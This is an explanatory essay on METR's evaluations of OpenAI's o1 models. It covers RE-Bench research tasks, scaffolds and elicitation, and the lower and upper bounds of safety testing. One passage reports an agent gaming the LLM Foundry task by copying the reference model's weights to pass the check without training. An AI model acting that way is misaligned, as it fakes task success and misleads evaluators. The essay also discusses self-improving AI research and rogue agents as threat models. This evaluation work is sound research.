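METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, not the version OpenAI released in December or o1 pro, which uses more computation on each answer. The system card mentioned this, but the card as a whole was so confusing about model versions that an attentive reader still got it wrong.

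In OpenAI's own tests, o1 often did no better than o1-preview and sometimes did worse. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, pointed this out on the day of the release. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. Roon wrote that the released o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way".

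Another commenter found this hard to believe and impossible to verify, and asked why OpenAI had not tested the current version and revised the document. Roon answered that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to show off what they can do.

Mowshowitz thought this defense made things worse. OpenAI had released the card alongside o1 and under o1's name. The card was meant to check whether o1 was dangerous, yet many of its results came from a substantially weaker model. Mowshowitz had written a whole draft before discovering this. He sent OpenAI a copy on December 11 and asked which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

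On this point Mowshowitz has the better argument. Advertising a product with a weaker version's scores only undersells it, but using those scores in a safety test can understate the danger, because a weak checkpoint's low score does not establish that the stronger release is safe. Roon's assurance that the released model was better makes the gap more worrying. Mowshowitz said he would be surprised if o1 belonged in OpenAI's "High" risk category, but he worried that the same combination of mistakes could let through a later model that did.

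METR's result was so much stronger than OpenAI's that Mowshowitz assumed METR had tested the final o1. The METR researcher corrected him, explaining that METR had received an earlier checkpoint of the full-sized model, so it had not tested o1-mini either.

This correction rules out the simplest explanation for the difference between the two sets of results, that METR got a high score because it had the finished product. METR's tasks differed from OpenAI's, and the two may have used different checkpoints, but METR had also spent time adapting its scaffold to the model. That fits another of Mowshowitz's complaints, that OpenAI had not got the best performance out of o1 in its own tests.

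The released o1 may well have done better than two hours in the same scaffold. A model that follows instructions more closely should make fewer mistakes with tools, and Roon said the released model did follow instructions better, though not in comparison with the checkpoint METR tested. Mowshowitz expected o1 to reach "plausibly even 4+ hours" before long, partly because METR considered about 70% of the failures potentially fixable. That forecast assumed further work on the model, and METR's December test could not confirm it.

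Like METR, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested a pre-release version of o1 that OpenAI later changed. They warned in their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) that an updated version might produce different findings. A similar warning beside each of OpenAI's own results would have prevented most of the confusion.

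## Results on AI research and development tasks

METR also gave o1-preview seven harder tasks modeled on the work of AI researchers. In September 2024, the adapted agent made some progress on two of them and did somewhat worse than the best public model. In November, o1-preview beat every human expert on one of the seven tasks using a different scaffold. METR published the tasks that month as RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench).

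### Why METR tested AI research separately

Neev Parikh, a member of METR's technical staff, explained why METR tests models on AI research in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A model that is very good at AI research can help improve itself, and the improved model can do the same, so its abilities in other areas might grow fast. Skill at AI research is therefore an early warning of other dangers. It is also distinct from the ability to survive alone, since a model could speed up research a great deal and still be bad at copying itself to new servers.

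The two dangers also require different levels of reliability. Barnes said in her October 2024 talk that a rogue agent would have to be very robust to gather resources while people try to stop it. In a laboratory, people can build safeguards around a model and get a large boost from it even if it often ruins its own work. An agent too erratic to do well on the general suite could therefore still matter for AI research.

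### The seven tasks

| Task | What the agent has to do | What METR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a kernel | Write faster low-level code for a function that runs on a GPU (the type of chip used for AI) | Running time |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that gives a language model extra training | Running time |
| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best settings for a model from tests on much smaller ones | Loss (prediction error) |
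| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division or exponentiation | Loss |
| Fix embedding | Repair a model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Loss |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Train a small model to answer questions better | How often a larger model prefers its answers |
| Rust contests | Write software that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust | Success rate |

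METR wanted tasks on which an agent could make some progress quickly but could hardly reach the maximum score in eight hours. It also added twists so that a model could not simply reproduce a tutorial. For example, one task requires the agent to build a language model without using division. Nobody does this in practice, but the restriction rules out standard components, so the agent has to invent substitutes. None of the tasks needs more than six GPUs, and the Rust task needs none.

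#### One task in detail

In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent starts with a working but slow script that prepares data, trains a model and converts it to another format. The agent has to make the script faster without changing its behavior. METR checks that the behavior is unchanged by comparing the finished model's weights with those of a reference model, allowing only a small total difference. The agent can run a scoring command at any time.

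The person who designed the task, usually an expert in that area, spent several days to a week on a reference solution. METR gives the starting code a score of 0 and the reference solution a score of 1. Parikh agreed with his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that scores between the two are roughly linear. For example, using invented times, if the original script takes 240 seconds and the reference takes 120, a script that takes 180 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 90 seconds scores 1.25. The first improvements are easy by design, so going from 0 to 0.5 takes much less skill than going from 0.5 to 1.

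One agent copied the reference model and proposed changing a few weights slightly to simulate the effects of training, instead of doing the training that the script was supposed to do. The copy would pass the similarity check in almost no time. METR called this cheating, although Parikh thought it might partly be a misunderstanding of the task. Barnes concluded that evaluators should always read the record of a run, even on tasks they have tested thoroughly with people.

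#### The human experts

For comparison, METR reports that 61 people with professional machine-learning experience made 71 eight-hour attempts, with an average score of 0.64. METR recruited them from graduate programs, its job applicants and its staff's professional contacts, and matched them to tasks in their field. Unlike the baseliners on the general suite, they could use language models.

METR asked the human experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. It acknowledged that pursuing both goals may have hurt their performance at both points. The professional contacts generally did best. Parikh thought the world's top engineers would score substantially higher still, which would lower the agents' rank against humans.

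### The September result

The September result comes second-hand from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI wrote that the adapted o1-preview agent could make "non-trivial progress" on two of the seven tasks. It did not name the two tasks or define "non-trivial", though on METR's scale the term presumably means a clear improvement on the starting code. OpenAI described the agent's performance as "somewhat below the best public model" but called the comparison imprecise because of problems with the speed of the API, the interface through which METR sent requests to a model on its developer's servers.

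A slow API matters more on these tasks than on the general suite. An agent repairing a server can usually finish despite slow replies. On the research tasks, the score depends on how much the agent improves the code before time runs out, so waiting for replies leaves less time for experiments. METR found the same problem when it later tested DeepSeek-V3, and noted that RE-Bench results are sensitive to how fast the hosting company serves the model.

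Suppose an agent has two hours, and in each cycle the model takes two minutes to write code that then takes three minutes to run. The agent completes 24 cycles. If the server running the model becomes three times slower, each cycle takes nine minutes and the agent completes only 13, although the model is just as capable as before. Slow servers reduce the number of cycles more for a reasoning model than for other models because it generates long chains of thought.

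OpenAI did not specify which model had the slow API, so the direction of the error is uncertain. If it was o1-preview, which seems likely because that model was unreleased and wrote so much, the score was too low. Slow replies are a handicap for customers, but they would matter less to a developer using the model for its own research, since it controls the servers.

METR limited time rather than money because, according to Parikh, time was the simplest thing to hold constant for both people and agents. With a money limit, METR would have wanted to vary spending on computing separately from spending on labor (or on tokens, for an agent), which is hard to arrange when people also do the tasks.

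### A better scaffold for o1-preview

For the November paper, METR tried the models in two scaffolds, Modular and AIDE. Modular was the simple loop from the general suite. AIDE was an open-source scaffold for machine-learning work that had performed best in OpenAI's own tests of machine-learning engineering. o1-preview did much better in AIDE than in Modular, while Claude did somewhat better in Modular. This account relies on Parikh's interview and a paper by AIDE's developers.

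*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) explains that AIDE treats the work as a search through different versions of a program. The model first drafts a complete solution, and AIDE runs it and records the score or error message. AIDE then picks the most promising version so far and asks the model for an improvement or a bug fix, which becomes a new branch. If a branch turns out badly, AIDE can return to an earlier version, which Triframe cannot do.

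Parikh suggested that AIDE suited o1-preview because the model seemed more inclined to answer questions than to act as an agent. In AIDE the model edits a single Python file, so each step is a bit like a question with a complete answer. He wasn't confident in this explanation and said testing a third scaffold might overturn it. But it fits the trouble with tools that METR had found in September.

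The single file is also a limitation. *AIDE* (2025) reports that the scaffold did poorly on tasks with larger codebases and on tasks where one improvement takes several steps. On the Rust task, it tended to repeat small patches instead of looking for a new strategy.

### Many short attempts

The other big change was in how agents spent their time. In a single eight-hour run, they improved quickly and then leveled off. METR got much better results with best-of-k, running the agent k times and keeping only the best score. Splitting eight hours into 16 half-hour attempts or four two-hour attempts uses the same total GPU time as one long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) did best with half-hour attempts and o1-preview with two-hour ones.

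Barnes thought this worked because models tend to go wrong partway through a task. Once a model has made a mistake, everything it writes afterwards builds on a slightly confused record, and a fresh start removes that record. As a hypothetical example, if each half-hour attempt had a 10% chance of finding a good approach, sixteen independent attempts would have an 81% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁶). An agent that kept whatever approach it chose in its first half hour would have only a 10% chance.

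Best-of-k also exposes a weakness in the comparison with people, because it works only if the agent can measure its own success and easily start again. In RE-Bench, the agent has a scoring command and METR can reset its virtual machine, but many real jobs offer no such measure or fresh start. Barnes gave the example of models that automate a whole research organization, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil everybody else's work.

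With repeated attempts, an agent can also score well by luck. METR left the scaling law task out of its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation because models often did well on it by guessing good numbers, which gives an unfair advantage to an agent that guesses many times. Still, a lot of machine-learning research consists of trying to improve a number that a computer can check, so best-of-k is probably a better guide to that work than to most other professional work.

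### How the agents compared with the experts

Given eight hours, agents built on o1-preview and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked between about the 10th and 40th percentiles of human experts, according to Labenz's summary of METR's results.

The agents led early on. They wrote and tested code within minutes, while people achieved little in the first two hours because they spent much of that time studying the problem and reading about it. *AIDE* reports that o1-preview in its scaffold, averaged over the seven tasks, outperformed the humans within six hours. This is compatible with a rank below the middle at eight hours if the experts overtook the agent near the end.

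At the largest budget, 64 hours, the best agents averaged about 0.6, close to the experts' average after eight hours, though the agents had far more GPU time by then. No person worked for 64 hours, so METR estimated human scores beyond eight hours by repeatedly drawing several people's attempts at the same task and keeping the best one from each draw. By this estimate, the experts were still well ahead of the agents.

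An eight-hour agent run used an average of 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens, which cost $123. Labenz put the cost of human labor at about 15 times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of the GPUs.

o1-preview's best result was on the kernel task, where its code was faster than that of all nine human experts. It used Triton, a programming language for GPUs, which METR had expected the best solutions to use. A METR employee later studied the solutions by o1-preview and the humans, combined their ideas and produced something faster still, so o1-preview had not reached the limit. The task suits AIDE unusually well, since the solution is one short program, each test is quick and the score is exact. Even so, beating nine specialists is far more than "non-trivial progress on two of seven tasks" would lead one to expect.

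### What the gains show about the first estimate

The September result understated what people could soon achieve with o1-preview. METR improved on that result with little effort by using a slightly adapted version of AIDE, and Parikh said that "we didn't really think about it that much". A METR researcher wrote in December 2024 that scaffolds such as AIDE had substantially improved o1-preview's coding since its release, and expected similar gains for o1.

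It is harder to work out how much of the gain came from AIDE, because METR had also introduced repeated attempts and the API may have been faster by November. The AIDE results are better evidence than the repeated attempts that METR had underestimated o1-preview relative to Claude. Repeated attempts helped Claude too, but Claude did worse in AIDE than in Modular. The total gain can't be calculated because OpenAI's text gave no scores for September.

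There is less evidence on o1. METR had no RE-Bench results for it when Parikh gave his interview on December 12. METR's DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, two months later, compares that model with o1, presumably the same early checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3 ranked at about the 24th percentile of the experts with eight hours per task, and o1 did substantially better. DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one hour. METR ran o1 in two-hour attempts, the length that had suited o1-preview.

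### Where models stand on these tasks now

In December 2024, Parikh said he would not be that surprised if agents matched the experts' eight-hour scores by the end of 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* shows models' progress since then, using pass rates calculated from the run logs METR released for its time-horizon work.

| Model | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o1 | 7% |
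| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

o1-preview could have a pass rate of only 1% despite its record on the kernel task because a run that improves the starting code but falls short of the pass mark counts as a failure. The time-horizon study also ran o1-preview in the duet scaffold, so the 1% doesn't measure what the model could do in AIDE.

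Small differences in the table mean little because there are only seven tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, passed 25% of its runs, a smaller share than the older GPT-5. When METR's first results for o3 put it below other models on RE-Bench, a commenter in *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* cautioned against giving the result much weight because it covered just five tasks. The rise from 1% to 97% is far too large to be due to chance from the small number of tasks.

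Barnes predicted in October 2024 that on tasks that have a clear score and are easy to restart, training would make a single run score as well as the best of k runs. If the logs record ordinary single runs, Claude Opus 4.6 has reached at least that level. Its score of 97% leaves a better model almost no room to improve on it, but the other models in the table score well below that, so RE-Bench is still useful for comparing models that differ a lot. Amazon ran RE-Bench on Nova 2.0 Lite, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model was good at inspecting code, changing it and solving problems step by step. Passing all seven tasks would still fall far short of Amazon's threshold for serious concern, which requires a system that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models.

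## Why METR thought its scores were too low

METR warned that both sets of scores might be too low. In September 2024, according to OpenAI's system card, it believed that people could get more out of o1-preview and o1-mini with more computation or a little fine-tuning (further training on examples of the relevant work). In December, it did not consider two hours a good upper bound for the early version of o1. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary of the reasons: METR's first work on the scaffold had raised the score significantly, about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, and it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. Later research supports some of these reasons much better than others.

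### Large gains from little work

A few days of scaffold work had raised o1-preview's performance from below that of the public models to level with the best of them. When so little effort raises a score that much, the evaluator has probably not found the best scaffold yet. The evaluator could be more confident that the score was near its limit if ten more changes had no effect.

However, the first change might fix the biggest problem and leave little for later ones to improve. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for weaker models at four levels of effort, and accuracy rose with effort from 0.711 to 0.793, 0.807 and 0.856. The first increase brought the largest gain, about 8 points, but the last still added about 5. The extra effort mostly refined a strategy that Claude had already found.

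A large first gain can also mean that the starting scaffold was unusually bad for the model. When METR (2024) tested scaffolds on GPT-4, two open-source ones did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest one. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. Some of o1-preview's improvement may therefore have come from fixing a poorly suited scaffold, and that gain cannot be repeated.

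The inference was right for o1-preview, since AIDE brought further gains on the research tasks within about two months. It holds less well for recent models. METR (2026) found no significant benefit from Claude Code or Codex, and its earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed no major improvement either.

### Failures that looked fixable

METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily somebody could remove them:

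| Type of failure | Meaning | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A little training, scaffold work or bug-fixing removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | Submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of the token budget left | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development set, then count what remains as failure |
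| Trade-off | A fix for one task may cause trouble on others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Choose either of the treatments above |

An attentive person without expertise in the task should be able to spot and correct a spurious habit. The habit should also produce errors in the same direction each time. A prompt or some training might change an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but an agent that errs in both directions is probably just bad at judging difficulty.

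In METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds, for example, GPT-5 running in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work for a user who did not exist. In other runs, the scoring program rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. Neither problem is much evidence of how well the model can program.

In September METR thought only a small proportion of the o1-preview agents' failures reflected fundamental limits. The 70% estimate for o1 is more precise. Kwa and colleagues later sorted 32 failed o1 runs by cause, which allows a rough check on that estimate. METR's guidelines list early submission and repetitive behavior as spurious, which would cover 18 of the runs, or 56%. Adding the six cases of poor planning or tool choice would bring the share to 75%. With so few runs, the 56% has a margin of error from chance of about 17 points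 either way. The 70% estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends on how one classifies the doubtful cases.

Many failures are hard to classify. METR's guidelines list giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, but giving up on a particular approach too easily as a trade-off. An agent that submits nonsense after ten minutes might have a bad habit or might have no idea how to continue, and the record of the run can look much the same either way. When METR published the guidelines, it acknowledged that it had not confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural or behave as it expected.

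Mowshowitz wrote that a problem with tool formats would be "super easy to fix". A METR researcher replied that the label "spurious" was rather broad and included many problems that small scaffold changes probably would not solve. In METR's experiments with earlier models, about half of the problems labeled "spurious" had been fixable with little effort.

#### From a failure rate to a corrected score

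If a hypothetical agent completes 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, the spurious failures make up 42% of all tasks (0.7 × 60%). If half of those can be fixed and every repaired attempt succeeds, the agent completes another 21% of the tasks, and its score rises from 40% to 61%.

The last condition is the least realistic. A run stops at its first fatal problem, so nobody knows what would have happened next. If an agent fails at the third step because it formats a command incorrectly, fixing the format only gets it to the fourth step, and the hard part of the task may come at the twentieth. The failed tasks are also harder on average than the ones the agent completed, so even the agent's usual 40% success rate may be too high an estimate for them.

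The corrected score depends heavily on how many repaired attempts succeed:

| Repaired attempts that succeed | Score if half the spurious failures are fixable | Score if all are fixable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 82% |
| 60% | 53% | 65% |
| 40% | 48% | 57% |
| 20% | 44% | 48% |

If the tasks are evenly spread, as in the earlier estimate for o1, a score of 40% corresponds to about half an hour of human work, 44% to less than 40 minutes, and 61% to about 80 minutes. So the same 70% could mean that the true time is more than twice the measured one or barely different from it.

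The table also assumes that repairs never turn a success into a failure. *AI4AI at Test-Time* counted both the cases that its best scaffolds corrected and those that they broke, where the model answered correctly without the scaffold but wrongly with it. If a repair broke one in ten of this agent's original successes, the score would be four points lower.

METR's guidelines let an evaluator fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the single mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The first two options show whether the agent can finish the task, while the third assumes that it can.

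### Missing information about training

A model trained to use tools learns to write commands in a particular format. If the scaffold expects a different format, the model can choose the right command and still get an error. METR's guidelines classify a failure as spurious if it results from missing information about how the tools work that a few lines in the prompt would supply. An evaluator who knew the training format could avoid the problem by designing the scaffold to accept it.

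How much METR lost by not knowing the format depends on whether OpenAI had trained the models on suitable tools. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it may have had no useful format to disclose. The wording of the December summary suggests that the early o1 had learned some formats. If so, knowing them could have helped METR more.

Other early reasoning models had similar trouble. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that R1, a Chinese model, sometimes called functions incorrectly, made up the results of its calls and failed to follow instructions. METR put R1's time horizon at 35 minutes. These similar problems make it less likely that a missing document from OpenAI explains most of o1's failures, and more likely that developers had focused on reasoning and given their models little practice at acting as agents.

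Codex provides a later test of the same question, because OpenAI wrote the scaffold and knows how it trained its models. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's Triframe. METR thought GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might use Codex much better, but doubted this would more than double the time horizon.

Information about training would also have helped METR interpret the failures it saw. A model that has never practiced long tasks with tools may stop failing at them after a little training, but the same failures are much more likely to reflect a real limit if the developer has already trained it on thousands of such tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI did share sensitive information with METR, and METR judged that the model had no risk-critical changes in architecture or training incentives.

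### Untried fine-tuning and computation

METR had its own evidence that fine-tuning could matter more than scaffolding. In experiments published in March 2024, it ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering research questions. With the simplest scaffold, the base GPT-4 model, which had only been trained to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the completion rate by about as much.

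METR then spent considerable effort on the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and file editing, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model a dramatically better agent once its developer has competently trained it to act as one.

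o1 falls between the two cases. It had far more training than the raw GPT-4, but it performed like a model with little practice as an agent. Barnes guessed in October 2024 that more fine-tuning on tasks with many steps would help o1 make better use of a larger computing budget. If the comparison with GPT-4 is any guide, this untried training could have produced a bigger improvement than further work on the scaffold.

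METR's GPT-4 figures are uncertain. METR had chosen some of the tasks because its agents had some but not complete success at them, which exaggerates differences between agents, and it had spent only a day or two helping the raw model. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and full access to the weights might have allowed larger gains.

Cheap improvements to a model can be very large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that certain methods applied after the main training are worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost. But a small team may not be able to match what a developer can do. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asked AI agents to carry out the additional training of raw language models. The raw models averaged 7.5% on its tests, and the developers' own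 finished versions averaged 51.1%. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, which closed about a third of the gap. The "small amounts of finetuning" that METR mentions would be much easier than the developers' full training, but may also bring a smaller benefit.

#### When more computation helps

Recent agents can score much higher with more time. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gave agents 50 circuit-design tasks and found that extending the time limit from two hours to six raised the scores of five model configurations by 14 to 20 percentage points. Extra time also narrowed the gaps between scaffolds. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, five scaffolds scored between 56% and 72% after two hours, but between 80% and 86% after six. An evaluator who stops early may therefore underrate a scaffold that is only slow.

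The same model at low effort gained nothing after the first two hours. In every low-effort run that was still unsuccessful at six hours, the agent had last changed the circuit within the first hour. Like this model, o1 often abandoned its tasks early. A larger budget would help such a model only if a scaffold made it continue or start again. METR's repeated attempts on the research tasks had this effect.

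*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found another limit in a study of agents that train other models. One kind of agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline. The extra tokens improved the results on school mathematics and short programming problems, mostly early in the run. On harder tasks the agent soon stopped improving, because it used the additional computation to refine its initial strategy when it needed a different one. METR could reasonably expect more computation to raise o1's score, but this evidence gives little reason to expect that o1 would then solve the longest tasks.

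### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If an agent repairs a broken server in one run out of five, the success proves that the model can do it with at least one combination of prompt and scaffold. The four failures show only that those attempts did not work, and there are far more possible prompts, tools and training methods than anyone could try. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the successes are real. A lucky guess, a memorized solution or a faulty scoring program can produce a false success, so evaluators need to read the successful runs as well.

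OpenAI's December system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also describes the company's own tests as "a lower bound for potential risks" and lists ways people might get more from the models: other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction and different scaffolds. Mowshowitz objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. Although one demonstration is enough to show that a model is dangerous, a developer's failure to produce one does not show that the model is safe.

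After her October talk, someone asked Barnes how an evaluator can be sure that weak elicitation isn't the only reason a model falls below a danger threshold. "Basically we can't," she said. Her priority was to fix silly failures, such as refusals or formatting mistakes, that make the score meaningless. She was willing to accept that a research team could raise a score by perhaps 30% with a lot of skilled work. A terrorist group that stole the model would have to do that work too, which is still a barrier.

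*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly says that evaluators should put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that evaluators could always do more to improve a score, and that how much effort is enough remains an open question. In one case it cites, researchers improved a model's results on a cybersecurity test up to 20-fold by letting it use tools and reason in writing, among other changes.

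#### Giving evaluators an advantage

Evaluators can get closer to an upper bound if they have better resources than the people whose misuse they want to predict. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors who try to make a model do something dangerous. The contractors are likely to outnumber lone terrorists, and each is probably more skilled, so if they fail, the terrorists will probably fail too.

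The advantage can also come from the model itself. A developer can give testers a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or let them fine-tune the model, even when ordinary users can do neither. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommended practices, calls for developers to give outside evaluators at least a version without refusals. It also recommends reading the records of runs to find and fix spurious failures and, as a bonus, training the model further on tasks similar to those in the test.

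Users had most of the advantages over METR, which had a small team and about two weeks with the first models. They would have months and could share their discoveries. Redwood Research points out that no test team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving after a model's release. It proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. This works only while the developer controls the weights and can restrict the model if a new result is alarming.

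Another approach is to leave a safety margin. Barnes suggested measuring how much elicitation had improved earlier models and allowing for a similar improvement in the next one. This works best when the models resemble each other. METR's scaffold work had added 8 points to GPT-4's score on one set of tasks. On a different set, the early o1's result rose from slightly under one hour to two, a gain of roughly 15 points or more if the tasks are evenly spread. A margin based on GPT-4 would have been too small for o1, because OpenAI had trained o1 in a new way.

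### Objections to the warning

An evaluator who keeps changing a scaffold until the score rises may only be fitting the scaffold to the test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), the study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score nearly doubled, notes that the best scaffolds often incorporate knowledge of the benchmark. For the software problems in that study, the best scaffolds had separate prompts for locating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. Some of Claude's improvement therefore reflects what programmers knew about the test, and might not carry over to other work.

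METR's separate development tasks gave it some protection against this. Under the guidelines, evaluators should also be suspicious if an agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks. Repairing spurious failures during the test weakens this protection, because the evaluator is then making changes in response to the test tasks.

Rerunning only the failures can also raise the score even if the repair does nothing. If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each attempt at a task, a second attempt will turn about 40% of its failures into successes. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the repair to every run, including the successful ones. In its guidelines, METR deliberately favors higher scores and tells evaluators not to choose which runs to repeat in a way that lowers the result. That is sensible for a safety test, but it makes the corrected score a worse estimate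 of ordinary performance.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly label failures as spurious, and underestimate one if a limitation is easy to fix but never shows up as a specific failure. For example, an awkward prompt might make a model's choices slightly worse throughout a run without causing any single mistake that evaluators could fix.

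The warning is also hard to refute because METR didn't say how much too low its scores might be. If nobody improves on them, a defender can reply that nobody has tried the right method. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should address this by stating how capable the model might become with more work, then later checking that projection against what other teams achieve. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR could not have declared that for either model, since it had named several promising ways itself.

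METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how far the early o1's score may have been too low. If two hours corresponds to a score of about 70%, failures account for the other 30 points, and 21 of those points are spurious. Turning half of the spurious failures into successes would raise the score to about 80%, or a little over three hours of human work under the even-spread assumption. Turning all of them into successes would raise it to 91%, or a little over five hours. METR's warning would have been too mild if other teams had scored well above 91% with the same checkpoint on the same tasks. If months of skilled work had left the score near 70%, most of the failures that METR called spurious would have been real.

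## How other tests of the same models compare

In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, a measure that puts models from GPT-2 onwards on one scale. The new figures seem at first to contradict METR's 2024 results: o1 gets about 40 minutes, down from two hours, and o1-preview is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) instead of level with it. A joint test of o1 by the American and British governments, from December 2024, provides a separate check on the model's trouble with tools.

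### How METR calculates a time horizon

To estimate a model's time horizon (the task length at which it should succeed half the time), Kwa and colleagues ran the model about eight times on each of 170 tasks and counted every run as a success or a failure. They set each task's length from the times of the people who had completed it, then fitted this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

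Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half. A model with a high β completes nearly every task shorter than its horizon and almost none of the longer ones, while the success rate of a model with a low β falls gradually as tasks get longer.

The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

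The curve also gives the task length for any other success rate. For 80%, METR (2026) gives the formula h × (1/4)^(1/β). Under METR's current method, o1's task length is 38 minutes at 50% success and 6 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.75. With this gentle slope, o1 has roughly a 30% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours in the original version. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

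### Why o1 can have both two hours and 38 minutes

The human-time equivalent from METR's 2024 tests compares a model's total score with the total that people reach within a time limit. The time horizon depends only on the task length at which the model's own success rate falls to half. The two measures can differ a lot if people often fail the tasks.

Suppose a suite has seven tasks, each twice as long as the one before. An agent has a horizon of 40 minutes and a β of 0.75, both close to o1's values. People with a two-hour limit have time for the first five tasks but succeed in only 70% of their attempts, a figure invented for this example.

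| Human time in minutes | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 83% | 74% | 63% | 50% | 37% | 26% | 17% | 50% |
| People with a two-hour limit | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The agent matches the score of people given two hours, although its time horizon is only 40 minutes. It fails some medium-length tasks but makes up for this by occasionally completing tasks that are too long for people to finish in two hours. If people never failed, they would pass the agent's score once their time limit reached 40 minutes.

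METR's baseliners failed in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. That would put o1's horizon at roughly 49 to 56 minutes.

An unusual mix of tasks can have the same effect even if people never fail. Suppose a set of ten tasks has one each that takes people 5, 10, 20 and 120 minutes, and six that take them three hours. The same agent would average 40% on this set, and people would need a limit of two hours per task to match it. METR's 2024 suite was not this lopsided, since few of its tasks took people more than four hours. The mix therefore probably explains less of o1's gap than human failures do, if METR counted those failures in its 2024 comparison.

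The two results also come from different tasks. The time-horizon study added the seven research tasks from RE-Bench, which it rated at eight hours each, and 66 tasks that take people less than 30 seconds. Nobody has published the same o1 runs scored both ways, so we don't know how much of the gap each cause explains.

### Why o1-preview leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists time horizons of 20 minutes 20 seconds for o1-preview, 11 minutes 24 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) and 9 minutes 10 seconds for GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, takes these figures directly from METR, according to its *METR Time Horizons*, so they are not independent evidence about METR's earlier finding that o1-preview and Claude were level.

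The figures also seem to come from two versions of METR's method. METR (2026) released a revision called Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. METR's estimates for the models in its 2024 tests, in minutes, are:

| Model | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 | −33% |
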